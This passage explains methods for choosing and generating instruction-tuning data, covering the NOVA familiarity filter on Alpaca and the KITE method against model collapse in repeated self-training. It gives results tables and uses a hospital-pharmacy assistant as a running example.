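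The method can't teach anything new, which is its most serious limit for a specialist developer. The hospital pharmacy wants its assistant to learn the rule about who approves unusual doses. This rule is new to the student model, so a filter that favours familiar claims would tend to remove the examples the pharmacy needs. The pharmacy could keep those examples and accept some risk of made-up answers elsewhere, or leave the rule out of the training data and let the assistant look it up in the handbook.

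### Selecting familiar examples from Alpaca

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, use familiarity to choose whole examples instead of single claims. Their filter, NOVA, has the student answer each instruction several times before training and calculates two numbers:

- *F*ins measures how much the student's answers vary, using their embeddings. A low value suggests that it understands the question.
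- *F*res measures how well the student knows the stored answer. A second model groups the student's answers by meaning, with two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then finds the group that the stored answer fits. If that group holds seven of ten answers, *F*res is 0.7. If the stored answer matches none of them, *F*res is close to zero.

The familiarity score is *F*res/*F*ins, so it is highest when the student gives consistent answers that agree with the stored one. Selecting examples by this score alone reduced false statements but made the student worse at following instructions. Si and colleagues therefore also ranked the examples with a model trained on experts' preferences and used the average of the two ranks.

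One student model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, and another trained on all of it. In biographies, 50.3% of the first student's claims were true, compared with 42.4% of the second's. Both answered every request and made about the same number of claims (17.9 and 17.1), so the first student was not more accurate because it said less.

Familiarity explains only part of the improvement. Three other selection methods, which don't measure familiarity, reached 47.9% to 48.2% with the same number of examples, so about two of the eight points are specific to NOVA.

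NOVA favors examples on which the student's answers agree, whereas Li and colleagues got their best results from examples on which the answers differed, but they tested different things. Li and colleagues measured reasoning, knowledge and programming, where a student may gain most from practicing what it has not yet mastered. NOVA's clearest gains are in avoiding false statements. Neither result shows that a developer can get both benefits from the same examples. AlpaGasus, which selected examples that a grader rated as accurate without considering what the student knew, did well in chat, but its MMLU score fell.

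### Repeated rounds of self-training

A student model can become the next generator and train on the data it generates. Researchers worry that this will lead to model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the rarer things the previous one could do. Shumailov and others described this effect in models trained repeatedly on their own output. Researchers later found that keeping the original human data in every round limits the damage.

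Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, followed five small models through five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote new instructions, which joined the human data and all the earlier generated data. The researchers then trained the original model afresh on the whole collection. GPT-5-mini checked the answers for every method, so most of the differences should come from the instructions. The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and academic knowledge:

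| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct data | With KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B) | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

No model collapsed, but adding five rounds of Self-Instruct data to the human data lowered all five models' scores. The losses were under one point, and they occurred even though a stronger model checked the answers.

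Luo and colleagues traced this to an imbalance between skills. They estimated which skills Llama 3 had mastered before and after training on generated data. It improved at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, and got worse at some of its weak points, such as algebra and scheduling. When the domain is unspecified, a model tends to write questions about what it can already do. Repetition makes this problem worse, because each round gives the weak subjects a smaller share of the data.

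Their own method, KITE, starts from the questions the model fails and estimates which skills they have in common. It then prompts for new questions on those skills, raising the chance of less likely words so that the questions vary more. Next, it samples several answers to each question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The measure is zero if all the answers mean the same and log 2 if they divide evenly between two unrelated meanings. Answers to which the model assigns low probability count for less.

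The program keeps questions with a middling level of agreement. Strong disagreement suggests that a question is beyond the model. Full agreement means either that the question is too easy or that the model is confidently wrong, and the measure can't distinguish these cases. Removing the step that targets weak skills lowered Llama 3's average from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its starting score. With all the steps, Llama 3.2 was still improving after nine rounds, though by less each time.

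These experiments don't show what happens when nobody checks the answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their models learned partly from GPT-5-mini, which verified and standardised every answer. If the pharmacy repeated the process with only its own model to check the answers, a false claim about a medicine could enter the data in every round. A filter based on the student's certainty might even favour that claim.
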